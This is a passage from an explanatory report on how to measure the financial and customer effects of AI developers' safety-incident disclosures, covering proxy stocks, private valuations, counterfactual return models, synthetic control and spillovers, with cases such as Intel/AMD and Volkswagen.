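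Lock-ups, which stop existing holders from selling until set dates, are a longer-lasting problem. Some staff could sell at once. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) gives the limit as 10% of their holdings, and MarketWatch puts the total at up to 315 million shares. Lock-ups end for up to 303 million more shares on each of December 15 and January 5, then for 353 million on each of January 19 and February 2. By then the number of shares available for trading will have more than doubled, to about 2.75 billion. A further 1.7 billion follow shortly after the annual results.

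Share prices don't fully allow for these dates, even though everyone knows them in advance. *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (Field and Hanka, 2001) studied 1,948 lock-ups and found an average abnormal return of −1.5% over the three days around expiry. A fall of that size would take over $20 billion off Anthropic's market value, and a researcher who dated a disclosure to December 15 could mistake it for the effect of an incident. Anthropic also joins the Nasdaq-100 index on December 21, according to the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, and funds that track the index will have to buy its shares around that date whatever the news.

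### Using an investor's share instead

For OpenAI, and for Anthropic before November 19, the nearest thing to a share price is that of a proxy stock, a listed company that owns a stake. Its main weakness is dilution:

holder's return from the stake = (value of stake ÷ holder's market value) × developer's return

If the stake is 10% of the holder's market value, a 10% fall in the developer's value lowers the holder's share price by 1%. A share that normally moves 2% a day often moves that much for other reasons. The developer would have to lose 40% of its value to lower the holder's share price by 4%, twice the usual daily move.

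The three most important investors here are SoftBank, Microsoft and Amazon. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, said in February 2026 that new investments would bring its stake in OpenAI to about 13%, worth $111 billion at the $852 billion valuation. Microsoft held about 27% after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Later investors have diluted that stake, so the $230 billion below is an upper limit. Amazon owned 1.94 billion Anthropic shares at the listing, according to Lichtenberg. They were worth $161 billion at $83 a share and about $235 billion at the December 3 close.

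The market values and daily moves in this table are round assumptions, which a researcher would replace with the figures for the event date:

| | SoftBank | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | $111 billion of OpenAI | $230 billion of OpenAI | $235 billion of Anthropic |
| Assumed market value of holder | $150 billion | $3,000 billion | $2,500 billion |
| Stake as share of that value | 74% | 7.7% | 9.4% |
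| Holder's move if developer loses 10% | −7.4% | −0.8% | −0.9% |
| Assumed normal daily move | 4% | 1.5% | 2% |
| Developer's loss needed for twice the normal move | 11% | 39% | 43% |

On these figures, SoftBank's share price is the only one of the three that could reveal a plausible loss, and even it would not reveal a 5% loss. This result depends heavily on SoftBank's assumed market value. At $300 billion, the smallest detectable loss would double to 22%. SoftBank also owns most of the chip designer Arm and borrows heavily, so its share price reacts strongly to almost any news about AI. It fell 14.5% on November 20, during a wider sell-off.

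SoftBank does have an advantage in timing. OpenAI's July 21 statement was public by 3:45 pm in New York, which was 4:45 the next morning in Tokyo. SoftBank's full trading session on July 22 therefore came after the news and before US markets reopened.

Even on Anthropic's best day, its effect on Amazon's share price was hard to distinguish from the market's. When Anthropic rose 15.86% on November 30, the gain on the stake should have lifted Amazon by about 1.1%. EconoTimes reported that the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% that day, so Amazon could have risen 1.1% without any stake. Amazon's exposure may be larger than this, because it also holds convertible notes. Converting all of them would raise its holding to 3.48 billion shares, although Lichtenberg notes that a 12% cap on Amazon's stake currently limits conversion.

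The formula also works only if the stake is the only link between the two companies. Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic, resell its models for a fee and sell competing models of their own. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years whether or not it uses the capacity. After an incident, that contract would protect Amazon's rental income unless Anthropic could no longer pay. Amazon's fees from reselling Claude might shrink, and its own models might gain customers. A researcher who divided Amazon's abnormal return by 9.4% to recover Anthropic's loss would include all of these effects in the estimate.

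### Prices from private deals

Private companies do have prices, but they come from occasional deals or from small markets with restricted access.

| Type of price | How it forms | How often it changes | Who can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding round | The developer negotiates with a few large investors | Every few months at most | Investors the developer invites |
| Tender offer | The developer or a buyer sets a price at which staff may sell | Perhaps once or twice a year | Staff and approved buyers |
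| Secondary platform | Existing holders and buyers agree individual sales | Quotes daily, sales irregularly | Mostly wealthy or professional investors, often with the developer's consent |
| Tokens and pre-listing contracts | Traders bet on the company's value, usually without owning its shares | Continuously | Depends on the venue; many exclude US residents |

Funding rounds are far too infrequent for an event study. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a valuation of $965 billion when it filed for its listing in June. In November its valuation was $1.5 trillion, 55% higher. Anthropic disclosed its three incidents between those dates. The disclosure could still have lowered the valuation, which might have risen by 60% without it, and revenue growth alone could hide a loss of that size.

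The headline valuations also tend to be too high, because the usual calculation applies the price of the newest shares to all the others. New investors often receive extra rights with their shares, such as getting their money back first if the company is sold cheaply. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev, 2020) modelled these rights for 135 US companies valued above $1 billion and found that the reported valuations were on average 48% above the fair value it calculated. The extra rights can also hide bad news, because they protect the newest investors from the first part of a loss.

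A tender offer has a fixed price while it is open, so news during those weeks can change only how many shares people want to sell. The developer can also postpone the offer after an incident. A record of completed offers would then leave out the times when the price would have been lowest.

Secondary platforms update more often, but each update includes old data. Suppose a platform publishes the average price of all sales in the past 30 days and the true value drops by 5% today. If sales are evenly spread, the published price will be down only 0.3% after two days. An event study with a two-day window would show almost none of the drop, and a month-long window would include a lot of other news.

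Tokens and pre-listing contracts react fastest and trade at night and at weekends, so they could help to date a leak. Their price levels are much less reliable. When Robinhood, a US broker, offered tokens linked to OpenAI to European customers in 2025, OpenAI said they were not equity in the company. If a contract on an ordinary share is priced too high, a trader can sell the contract and buy the share. That trade is hard or impossible when the company is private, so enthusiasm can push the price far from any reasonable value. Similarly, the share price of Destiny Tech100, a listed fund that holds stakes in private technology companies, rose in April 2024 to more than ten times the value of its holdings per share.

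Researchers can use Anthropic's listing to test these sources by checking which source's last private quotes before November 19 came closest to the first market prices. A close match would show only that the source had the price level about right, but an event study needs the price change on a particular day.

### What customers do

Customer data are available for both private and listed developers, and customer behaviour matters in its own right, but the data are uneven. Strauss and O'Reilly complained in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic told the public less about their finances and operations than listed companies did (*AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*). Anthropic's prospectus has since filled part of that gap, but company accounts are quarterly at best, so researchers depend on outside estimates for daily or weekly changes.

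App analytics firms estimate daily downloads and uninstalls, but these estimates cover consumers on phones and miss most business use. Payment card records show subscriptions with a delay, because someone who cancels halfway through a monthly plan still counts as a customer until it runs out. Services that route requests to many models publish traffic by model, but people who choose a service that makes switching easy probably switch more than others do. Large business contracts bring in much of the money and are the slowest to change, since a company that loses confidence in a developer in July may have paid until the following spring.

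Card records of payments to Anthropic would miss customers who buy through cloud marketplaces, because those customers pay the cloud company. Lichtenberg reported from the prospectus that marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 but roughly 44% between January and September 2026.

The best-documented customer reaction of the year was to a military contract, not a safety incident. In late February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models to the US Department of Defense, just after Anthropic had refused the department's terms. A campaign called QuitGPT was already urging people to cancel ChatGPT, and it grew quickly. Sensor Tower, an app analytics firm, estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% from Friday to Saturday, February 28, compared with a usual day-to-day change of 9% over the previous month. On Saturday, US downloads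 of ChatGPT fell by 13% and downloads of Claude rose by 51%. ChatGPT downloads fell by a further 5% on Sunday. TechCrunch published the figures on March 2.

The timing is good evidence of a real reaction, but the size of the reaction is much less certain. A rise of 295% means about four times as many uninstalls as on Friday, but Sensor Tower's percentages came without the underlying numbers. If 0.05% of users normally delete the app in a day, about 0.2% did so on that Saturday, and OpenAI lost an extra 0.15% of its app users. Some may have kept using ChatGPT in a browser, and deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription. The campaign counted more than 1.5 million participants in early March, but this included people who had only signed up or shared its message. Claude's downloads can't show what would otherwise have happened to ChatGPT's, because some of the people who left ChatGPT went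 to Claude.

Fast growth makes smaller losses hard to see. According to AiSeek, Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, which is average growth of about 24% a month. At that rate, a developer makes up a 5% loss of revenue in about a week, so a monthly chart might show only a slightly smaller rise.

### Millions of users, one treated firm

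Data on millions of users doesn't make up for having too few developers, because a disclosure reaches all of a developer's users at the same time. Other changes at the developer that month, such as a price change, an outage or a new model, also reach all of them at once, so their effects don't average out, however many users the study includes.

Suppose a researcher measures the change in average spending per user. Individual changes have a standard deviation of 50%, and shared events move the average for the whole firm by a typical 2% a month. With n users, the standard error of the average is

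√(50%² ÷ n + 2%²)

With a million users, the first part falls to 50% ÷ √1,000,000 = 0.05%, but the second part stays at 2%. A researcher who treats the users as independent will report a standard error of 0.05% and conclude that a 1% fall in spending is 20 standard errors from zero. The correct standard error is 2%, so a 1% fall is well within an ordinary month's variation.

User data help more when the disclosure reaches only some of a developer's users. If news of an incident spread in one country weeks before it reached another, a researcher could compare the developer's customers in the two countries during those weeks, and the effect of a new model released in both at once would cancel out. Even then, the separately treated groups would be countries, not individual users.

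## Predicting the return without the disclosure

The market model is only one way to estimate the counterfactual return. Take the invented day from earlier, when the market fell by 1% and a $400 billion developer fell by 5%, and suppose that AI shares as a group fell by 3%. The usual methods then give these results:

| Method | Counterfactual return | Abnormal return | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
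| Constant mean | +0.1% | −5.1% | $20.4 billion |
| Market-adjusted return | −1.0% | −4.0% | $16.0 billion |
| Market model | −1.5% | −3.5% | $14.0 billion |
| Market model plus an AI factor | −3.3% | −1.7% | $6.8 billion |
| Average of two matched firms | −2.6% | −2.4% | $9.6 billion |
| Synthetic control | −3.0% | −2.0% | $8.0 billion |

The largest estimate is three times the smallest, although every row uses the same share on the same day.

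### From a plain average to several factors

The constant mean model uses only the share's own history. It is R = m + e, where m is the share's average daily return over the estimation window, and m is also the prediction for the event day. If the market moves that day, the whole move is wrongly included in the estimated reaction to the news. Even so, MacKinlay reached the same conclusions about earnings announcements with this model as with the market model. His estimates were somewhat less precise, with a standard error of 0.130 points instead of 0.104 for the average reaction to good news. His announcements were spread over five years, so rises and falls in the market largely cancelled out, which cannot happen with a single disclosure.

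The market-adjusted return, R − M, sets every share's sensitivity to the market at 1, so it needs no past returns to estimate that sensitivity. Researchers use it for newly listed companies, but MacKinlay advises using it only when necessary.

The market model estimates that sensitivity, b, from the estimation window. It fails when something other than the broad market moves the share. A factor model adds those other influences:

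R = a + b₁F₁ + b₂F₂ + … + e

Each F is usually the return on a portfolio that represents one common influence. The best-known version, by Eugene Fama and Kenneth French, uses the market return, the difference in returns between small and large companies, and the difference in returns between shares that are cheap and expensive relative to book value. MacKinlay reports that extra factors usually explain little that the market does not. The main exception is when the sampled firms all come from one industry, as in a study of AI developers.

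### What an AI factor adds

*Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026) reported that Anthropic was down 9% on the morning of November 24, 2026. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, were down 8%, while the S&P 500 was down only 0.65%. A market model with b = 2 would predict a return of −1.3% for Anthropic, leaving an abnormal return of −7.7%. If the researcher instead predicted that Anthropic would move with the two computing companies, the abnormal return would be −1%. If Anthropic had disclosed an incident that morning, the estimated effect of the disclosure would have depended heavily on which method the researcher chose.

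AI shares often move together like this, on news about chips, capital spending or new models. Four days earlier, The Brussels Times' *Anthropic stock plunges at the opening bell on Wall Street* (2026) had linked a fall in Anthropic's shares to doubts about whether companies could sustain their spending on AI. The simplest AI factor is the average return on a basket of AI shares minus the return on the broad index. In the invented case that is −3% − (−1%) = −2%. With a sensitivity of 0.9, it adds −1.8% to the market model's −1.5% and gives the −3.3% in the table. The basket has to exclude the treated firm, or the prediction would include part of the reaction. Even then, news about Anthropic may move the basket. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) reports that investors widely see the company as a proxy for the whole AI trade.

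A researcher can also build an AI factor from how much people use AI. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, did this with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. They took three weekly series from January 2024 to April 2026: tokens processed (the chunks of text that models read and write), dollars spent and active users. They calculated the growth rate of each, put the three on a common scale and combined them into the one weighted sum that captures most of their shared movement, known as the first principal component. It accounts for 56.5% of their combined variance. For each listed US company they then fitted

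R = a + b₁AI + b₂M + e

over the previous 13 weeks, where AI is the new factor, and sorted companies into five groups by b₁.

The estimates suggest that omitting such a factor could badly distort an event study. They imply that in a week when AI use grew one standard deviation faster than usual, the average company had an extra return of about +2.9% in the most exposed group and −3.4% in the least exposed. These figures are probably too large, because each b₁ is estimated from only 13 returns, and sorting by a noisy estimate tends to put companies whose estimates are too high by chance in the top group.

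The same study's evidence on model releases is weaker. Over the five trading days after releases by major AI laboratories, the most exposed group returned 1.7 percentage points more than the least exposed, or 0.9 points more after adjustment for the usual factors. The adjusted figure is only weakly significant. If a developer in the most exposed group disclosed an incident just as a rival released a model, and the true reaction was −3.5%, a comparison with the least exposed group could show a reaction of only −1.8%.

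This factor cannot replace a basket of AI shares, because it is weekly and the average exposure of high-technology companies to it is close to zero. Retailers have the highest average exposure, and the chipmaker AMD has one of the most negative. Borri and colleagues also found that shares with a high b₁ returned 0.60 points more in the following week than shares with a low b₁. The gap was still 0.53 points when they controlled for a basket of AI funds while estimating b₁, and 0.35 points when they controlled for chip shares. Growth in AI use and the mood of AI investors therefore seem to be partly separate influences on returns, and investor mood probably matters more in a daily study of a developer's shares.

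### Matched firms and synthetic control

A researcher can also look for other shares that respond to the factors in the same way, without naming the factors. The simple version is to average the returns of firms of similar size and business. In the table, the two matched firms fell by 2.2% and 3.0%, so the counterfactual return is −2.6%. This method needs little historical data, but firms in the same business can differ greatly in their sensitivity to the market.

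Synthetic control chooses the mix by calculation. The researcher takes a pool of untreated shares with returns R₁, R₂ and so on, and finds the weights w₁, w₂ and so on that minimize

the sum over the estimation window of (R − w₁R₁ − w₂R₂ − …)²

No weight may be negative, and in the original version the weights add up to 1. Suppose the mix that best matches the developer's share is 50% cloud company, 30% chipmaker and 20% software company. If these fall by 4%, 3% and 0.5% on the day of the disclosure, the counterfactual return is −(2.0 + 0.9 + 0.1) = −3.0%. A mix that has tracked the share through many kinds of news probably has about the same exposure to each kind, even if the researcher cannot list them. A variant called generalized synthetic control estimates common factors from the untreated shares, then estimates how sensitive the treated share is to them.

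Synthetic control fails if no mix fits the share's past, or if a mix fits only by luck. *An Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods Using Placebo Event Studies* (2026), published by the US Federal Reserve, compared 13 estimators outside finance, in more than 134,000 tests on data for US states. No estimator was best throughout, and methods like synthetic control sometimes did worse than simpler ones. Accuracy varied from state to state at least as much as from method to method.

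### Where the errors come from

Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu compare these methods under one assumption, that without the event the average return of the treated firms would be a + bF. F stands for all the factors that move the shares, known or unknown, and b for stable sensitivities to them. The error in an abnormal return is then

error = (a − â) + (bF − b̂F°) + e

Here â and b̂ are the researcher's estimates, F° is the set of factors in the researcher's model, and e is the firms' own noise. With many treated firms e averages out, but with one it stays. If the researcher uses the average of untreated firms instead, the main error is the difference in sensitivity between the two groups, multiplied by F. All the methods also require that prices did not react before some known date. Beyond that, their requirements differ:

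| Method | When it gives the right answer on average |
|---|---|
| Market or factor model | The model includes every factor that matters, and the estimation window is long |
| Average of untreated firms | Chance decides which firms have the event, and both groups are large |
| Synthetic control | Sensitivities are stable, the pool of untreated shares is large and the estimation window is long |

The market's return multiplies any error in b, so the resulting error in the predicted return is largest on volatile days, as in the earlier example of a 6% fall.

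Small errors add up over long windows. If b is too high by 0.1 and the market earns 6% a year more than safe assets, the estimated abnormal return is 1.8 percentage points too low after three years, and averaging over more firms does not reduce this error.

Errors can also be large when the timing of events depends on market conditions. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu simulated 500 firms, gave about a tenth of them a true reaction of 3%, and left one of two factors out of the model. When event days were random, the average error on those days was −0.07 points. When events tended to fall on days when the missing factor was high, the average error was 2.71 points, nearly as large as the reaction itself. Generalized synthetic control was off by 0.01 points. A plain comparison with untreated firms had an average error of zero because the treated firms were chosen at random.

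Short windows remain reliable if the events are spread over many unrelated dates. The market rises by about 0.05% on an average day, so even a large error in b matters little on average compared with a reaction of 1% or more. The AI disclosures of summer 2026 don't fit this description well, because there were few of them, they came within weeks of each other, and one prompted another. A study of a single disclosure cannot rely on averaging, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu regard such estimates as case studies.

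### Four published results, recalculated

The clearest example comes from the financial crisis. At 3 pm on November 21, 2008, news leaked that Timothy Geithner would be nominated as US Treasury Secretary. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues reported in 2016 that financial firms with ties to him then rose much more than others. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu recalculated the effect over 11 trading days. For firms whose executives had met Geithner, according to his official diary, the average gain per day in percentage points was:

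| Method | Compared with other financial firms | Compared with all listed firms |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| One market factor | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Three Fama-French factors | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Synthetic control | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Generalized synthetic control | 1.2 | 0.1 |

The effect disappears only with synthetic methods and the wider pool. The connected firms had an average b of 1.43, compared with 0.83 for the other financial firms, and the market was volatile. It rose 6.5% on November 24, so the 0.60 difference in b alone would have produced a gap in returns of 3.9 percentage points, nearly half of the 8.4 points observed that day.

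This is strong evidence that the original figure was too high, but weaker evidence that the connections were worth nothing, because the estimate of 0.4, with a standard error of 0.7, is compatible with a gain of more than 1 point a day.

The second recalculation concerns companies that join the S&P 500 index. The choice of method made little difference on the day of the announcement. For the 1990s, all five methods gave a gain of between 4.6% and 4.8%. But the shares had also risen in the months before, which some researchers took as a sign that investors had guessed the news. The companies had been gaining about 0.13% a day, compared with 0.03% for the index, a gap that adds up to 10 percentage points over 100 days. Synthetic control removed nearly all of this apparent early reaction. A drift in AI shares before a disclosure may likewise come from a missing factor rather than a leak.

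The third covers 14,847 merger announcements by the buying companies. Over three days, the average reaction was 0.8% with a market adjustment and 0.7% with generalized synthetic control. Over a year, the estimates differed widely by method. The buyers had done unusually well before the announcement, so the one-factor model's intercept for them was 0.08% a day, which adds 20 percentage points to the predicted return over 250 days. A buyer whose returns went back to normal would therefore appear to have lost value because of the merger. An estimation window that covers an AI boom has the same effect, although the error would be small over two days.

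The fourth tests the models against a better comparison, the losing bidders in long contests for the same target. The losers are a natural stand-in for the winners, and the two groups had similar market sensitivities (1.11 and 1.15). Compared with the losers, the winners declined slightly over the following three years. The factor models and ordinary synthetic control showed much larger and continuing declines. Only generalized synthetic control came close to the comparison with losers, so using a synthetic method does not by itself make long-window estimates reliable.

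### Ten days of history

Estimation windows in published studies range from 30 to 750 days, and results change little once the window exceeds about 100, according to EventStudyTools' *Event Study Application Blueprint*. Anthropic had ten daily returns by December 4, 2026. The standard error of b shows the cost:

standard error of b = residual volatility ÷ (market volatility × √days)

Residual volatility is the typical daily size of e, the part of the return that the market does not explain. If it is 4% and the market's volatility is 1%, the standard error with ten days is 4 ÷ (1 × √10), or about 1.3. On a day when the market falls by 2%, the prediction is uncertain by 2 × 1.3, or about 2.5 points, because of b alone. MacKinlay's formula for the total error also includes the uncertainty in a and the share's own noise on the day:

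| Days of history | Standard error of b | Uncertainty from b when the market falls 2% | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 30 | 0.7 | 1.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.8 points | 4.1 points |
| 250 | 0.25 | 0.5 points | 4.0 points |

An abnormal return would have to exceed about 11% to pass the usual significance test with ten days of price history, and about 8% with 250 days. The threshold stays high because most of the uncertainty comes from noise in the share's own returns, which a longer history does not reduce. A longer history helps more when the event window is long. For example, if the market falls by 10% over a ten-day window, an error of 1.3 in b shifts the predicted return by 13 percentage points.

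The assumed residual volatility of 4% is also optimistic. Anthropic's typical daily move in its first weeks was about 7.5%. With residual volatility of 7%, the standard error of b would be 2.2.

The S&P 500 dropped by nearly 2% on November 20, Anthropic's second day of trading, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Shares Tank After Huge IPO As the Nasdaq Erases 2026 Gains* (2026), and Anthropic closed 9.1% lower. Suppose a researcher later estimated b at 2 from ten other days, with a standard error of 1.3. The 95% range for b would run from about −1 to 5, and the abnormal return on November 20 would range from −11% at the low end of b to +1% at the high end.

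Researchers have several ways to improve the estimate:

- **Borrow from similar companies.** Suppose the b's of comparable AI companies average 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the developer's own ten days give 3.5. Weighting each figure by its precision gives about 2.2, with a standard error of just under 0.5. The uncertainty on the day of a 2% fall drops from 2.5 points to 0.9. This works only if the developer resembles the others, and companies that rent out computing power often carry heavy debts, which raise their b.
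- **Use returns within the day.** Ten sessions contain 780 five-minute returns, which would cut the standard error of b to about 0.14 if the share responded to the market at once. Brown and Warner, in their 1985 work on daily returns, discuss the difficulty that arises when a share's return and the index's cover different trading intervals. If the share reacts a few minutes late, five-minute data make b look too low. They also leave out the overnight moves, when many companies publish news.
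- **Use later returns.** A researcher writing in mid-April 2027 will have 100 daily returns for Anthropic, most of them from after December. Estimating b on returns from after the event assumes that the disclosure did not change how the share responds to the market.

Minute-by-minute prices also allow a shorter event window, during which the market has less time to move, so a mistake in b matters less. But Casini and McCloskey (2025), in *Identification, Estimation and Inference in High-Frequency Event Study Regressions*, show that a narrow window is not enough to identify a causal effect. They studied regressions on the size of a policy surprise, but their warning also applies when a developer publishes an incident report and a new model in the same half hour.

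### When the best matches are a few rivals

Synthetic control needs a large pool of shares that move like the treated one. The companies most similar to Anthropic are other AI developers, but few have a usable share price. The listed specialists, Zhipu and MiniMax, trade in Hong Kong, where the market closes before New York's opens.

With so few candidates, one rival can receive most of the weight. If a rival with a 60% weight falls by 3% because of an unrelated lawsuit, the counterfactual drops by 1.8 points and the study understates a negative reaction by that amount. The disclosure itself can also bias the counterfactual by moving the rival's price.

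The pool may also contain no mix that fits. If the developer has a b of 3 and no share in the pool exceeds 2, non-negative weights that add up to 1 cannot produce a mix above 2. On a day when the market falls by 2%, the counterfactual is then at least 2 points too high. Negative weights, which mean betting against a share, would widen the range of possible mixes, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu could not extend their proof to that case. With a short history, such as ten returns for 50 candidate shares, the calculation may find a mix that matches the past closely by chance but predicts nothing.

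A wider pool of companies can improve the match. In the Geithner case, adding companies from outside finance raised the mix's b from 1.33 to 1.38, closer to the target of 1.43. For an AI developer, the wider pool would include chipmakers, cloud companies, power producers and software firms. A mix of these can reproduce the effect of news about chips or capital spending, but not of news that affects only developers. If one laboratory halves its prices, for example, every other developer's shares may fall while its customers' shares rise. The mix would not reproduce the fall, so a study would attribute it to any disclosure made that day.

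## Choosing the untreated firms

Other companies' returns can stand in for a developer's counterfactual return only if the disclosure did not affect those companies. Economists call this the no-interference assumption, meaning that a firm's outcome can depend on its own disclosure but not on another firm's. This is separate from parallel trends. Even if two developers had grown at the same rate for years and would have continued to, comparing them would still fail if one developer's incident changed the other's sales.

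Researchers often don't address whether the treatment also affects the untreated firms. *Spillover Effects in Empirical Corporate Finance* (Berg, Reisinger and Streitz, 2020) surveyed 610 papers published in the main economics and finance journals in 2017. Of the 103 that used difference-in-differences, only 22 discussed such spillovers and 17 tried to measure them.

### Why a small industry strains the assumption

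The market for advanced AI models has few competitors, so a safety incident at one developer may win customers for its rivals, which makes them risky to use as untreated firms. If one of a city's three restaurants fails a hygiene inspection and loses 40 regulars, the other two might gain 20 each. If the city has 500 restaurants, the other 499 gain less than a tenth of a customer each on average, and a researcher can safely treat them as unaffected.

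A developer's disclosure can hurt its rivals in at least two ways. Investors may suspect that the rivals have the same problem, a suspicion that would have been correct about Anthropic in July 2026. They may also expect new rules that raise costs for every developer, including those with no incident.

Rivals can also gain if customers leave the developer that had the incident but still want an AI model. How much they gain depends partly on their spare capacity. In the standard models of competition that Berg and colleagues worked through, a firm already producing all it can gets no benefit when its competitors run into trouble. By the same logic, a rival with no spare computing power could not take on many of the departing customers, at least not quickly.

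### What the comparison then measures

Suppose parallel trends holds exactly, so that without the disclosure both firms would have changed by the same amount, g. The disclosure changes the treated firm's outcome by D, the direct effect, and the comparison firm's by S, the spillover. Difference-in-differences gives

estimate = (g + D) − (g + S) = D − S

Subtracting the comparison firm's change removes the common change g, as it should, but leaves S in the estimate. With a direct effect of −6% and contagion of −2%, the estimate is −6% − (−2%) = −4%. If the comparison firm instead gains 2% from the treated firm's trouble, the estimate is −6% − 2% = −8%, twice as large, although the direct effect is the same.

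Spillovers make an estimate conservative, meaning that the true effect is at least as large, only when they take the form of contagion, though researchers sometimes claim this of spillovers in general. Even under contagion, the size of the error is unknown, and a large enough spillover reverses the estimate's sign. Suppose Google discloses an incident that lowers Alphabet's value by 0.2% and, because investors now expect stricter rules, lowers Anthropic's by 2%. Using Anthropic as the comparison firm gives −0.2% − (−2%) = +1.8%, so Alphabet appears to have profited from its own incident. This could easily happen in AI, where some developers are small parts of very large companies and others only develop AI.

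Averaging over several rivals helps only if their spillovers cancel. If one rival falls 2% and another rises 2%, the average S is zero and the estimate is the correct −6%, but the researcher could not tell from the data that the spillovers had cancelled.

### Counting a lost customer twice

Competitive spillover exaggerates the estimated loss when customers move to the untreated firm. Suppose developers A and B have 50 business users each, and 5 of A's users move to B after A discloses an incident. A has lost 10% of its users and B has gained 10%. With B as the untreated firm, the difference-in-differences estimate is −10% − (+10%) = −20%, twice A's actual loss, because each user who moved counts both as a loss for A and as growth that A is assumed to have missed.

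The size of the error depends on where the users go and how large the comparison firm is:

| What A's 5 lost users do | Size of B | Change at B | Estimate for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All move to B | 50 users | +10% | −20% |
| 2 move to B, 3 stop using AI | 50 users | +4% | −14% |
| All move to B | 500 users | +1% | −11% |
| All stop using AI | 50 users | 0% | −10% |

On one day of the ChatGPT boycott in February 2026, ChatGPT's US downloads fell by 13% and Claude's rose by 51%. A researcher who used Claude as the comparison would have turned that 13% fall into an estimated effect of −64 percentage points.

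A researcher who can follow individual accounts can see which users moved to which developer, and so can measure S directly. App analytics firms and card companies have some of this data. Without it, the researcher can check the total number of users across all developers. If A loses users but the total doesn't fall, most of those users probably went to rivals.

### Intel, AMD and the index that contains both

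On July 23, 2020, the chipmaker Intel disclosed long delays in its next manufacturing technology. The next day its shares fell by about 16%, while those of its main competitor, AMD, rose by about as much. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), of the economic consulting firm the Brattle Group, use the case in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* to warn expert witnesses about a less obvious version of the same error.

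Using AMD alone as the comparison for Intel would give a loss of about 32%, though nobody is likely to do this. An expert might well add an index of chip shares to the market model, however, to remove industry-wide news. If the index includes AMD, AMD's gain raises it. Intel's shares normally rise with the index, so the model predicts too high a return for Intel, and Intel's abnormal return is too negative.

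The error in the abnormal return is

error = −b × w × S

where b is the treated firm's sensitivity to the index, w is the rival's weight in it, and S is the spillover on the rival. If AMD made up 10% of the index and Intel's b was 1.2 (both invented), the error would be −1.2 × 10% × 16%, or about −1.9 points. That is far less than the error from using AMD alone, but in a lawsuit over a company worth $200 billion it would add almost $4 billion to the estimated loss.

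Contagion has the opposite effect. Johannesson and colleagues' example involves good news, but the same arithmetic applies to bad news. When the US drug regulator approved Biogen's Alzheimer's treatment on June 7, 2021, shares in Eli Lilly also rose, because Lilly was developing a similar drug. Lilly's rise would have lifted any industry index that included it, so Biogen's gain relative to that index would have looked too small.

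An AI safety disclosure used to barely move a broad market index, because any one rival was a tiny part of it. The effect is larger when much of the market depends on AI. If AI-related companies make up a third of the index and a disclosure lowers them all by 1.5%, the index falls by 0.5%. For a developer with a b of 2, the predicted return is then one percentage point too low, so the study understates the loss by one point.

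Johannesson and colleagues suggest several checks, such as leaving affected rivals out of the industry index, using the broad market alone or looking at price movements within the day. Another is to replace the industry index's actual return with the return predicted from the market's return that day. This removes the spillover, but also any real industry news from the same day, which the index was included to capture.

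### The Volkswagen scandal

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced emissions only during the test. A researcher measuring what this cost Volkswagen might have chosen BMW and Mercedes-Benz for comparison, since they were also German, sold cars in the same country and made some diesels.

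*Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) shows why using other German carmakers as controls for Volkswagen would have been a mistake. The study excluded Volkswagen and compared the other German brands, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, as the treated group with carmakers from other countries. Its difference-in-differences estimate therefore measures only the spillover onto those German brands.

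They combined this comparison with a demand model, which estimates how much buyers are willing to pay for each car from its price, sales and features. According to the model, the scandal lowered buyers' valuation of the other German makers' cars by $2,057 on average and cut those makers' annual US sales by 34.6%. If Volkswagen's own sales had fallen by 40%, a study that compared it with BMW and Mercedes-Benz would have found a loss of only about 5 percentage points, because the scandal reduced their sales too.

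The demand model also separates effects that a plain comparison would combine. In an earlier working paper, Bachmann and colleagues attributed most of the decline to damaged reputation. Buyers turning away from diesel cars in general added to the decline, and former Volkswagen customers who switched to another German brand partly offset it. Contagion and competition were therefore both present, but contagion was much stronger. The researchers also found supporting evidence in internet searches and the sentiment of social media posts, which would be hard to explain if only the supply of cars had changed.

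The working paper estimated the lost sales at about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion. The direction of this result is more certain than its size, because the scandal may also have affected the comparison group. If some people who gave up on Volkswagen bought a Toyota, Toyota's sales rose because of the scandal, and the simple comparison with non-German makers overstates the fall at BMW and Mercedes-Benz. A demand model can account for such switching if it describes buyers' second choices correctly.

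It is also debatable how much of the effect was guilt by association. In 2020 Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz cars, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle US claims that it too had cheated on diesel emissions tests. Some buyers who avoided Mercedes-Benz in 2016 may have correctly suspected it of cheating.

An AI version of this study would need one group of firms that shares a reputation and another that doesn't. The car study divided firms by nationality. The dividing line is less clear for AI, because after an incident the public might group together all chatbots, all agents that act on their own, or all American laboratories. If a researcher drew the line in the wrong place, both groups would include firms affected by the incident, and the study would underestimate the spillover.

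### A Monday when the whole sector moved

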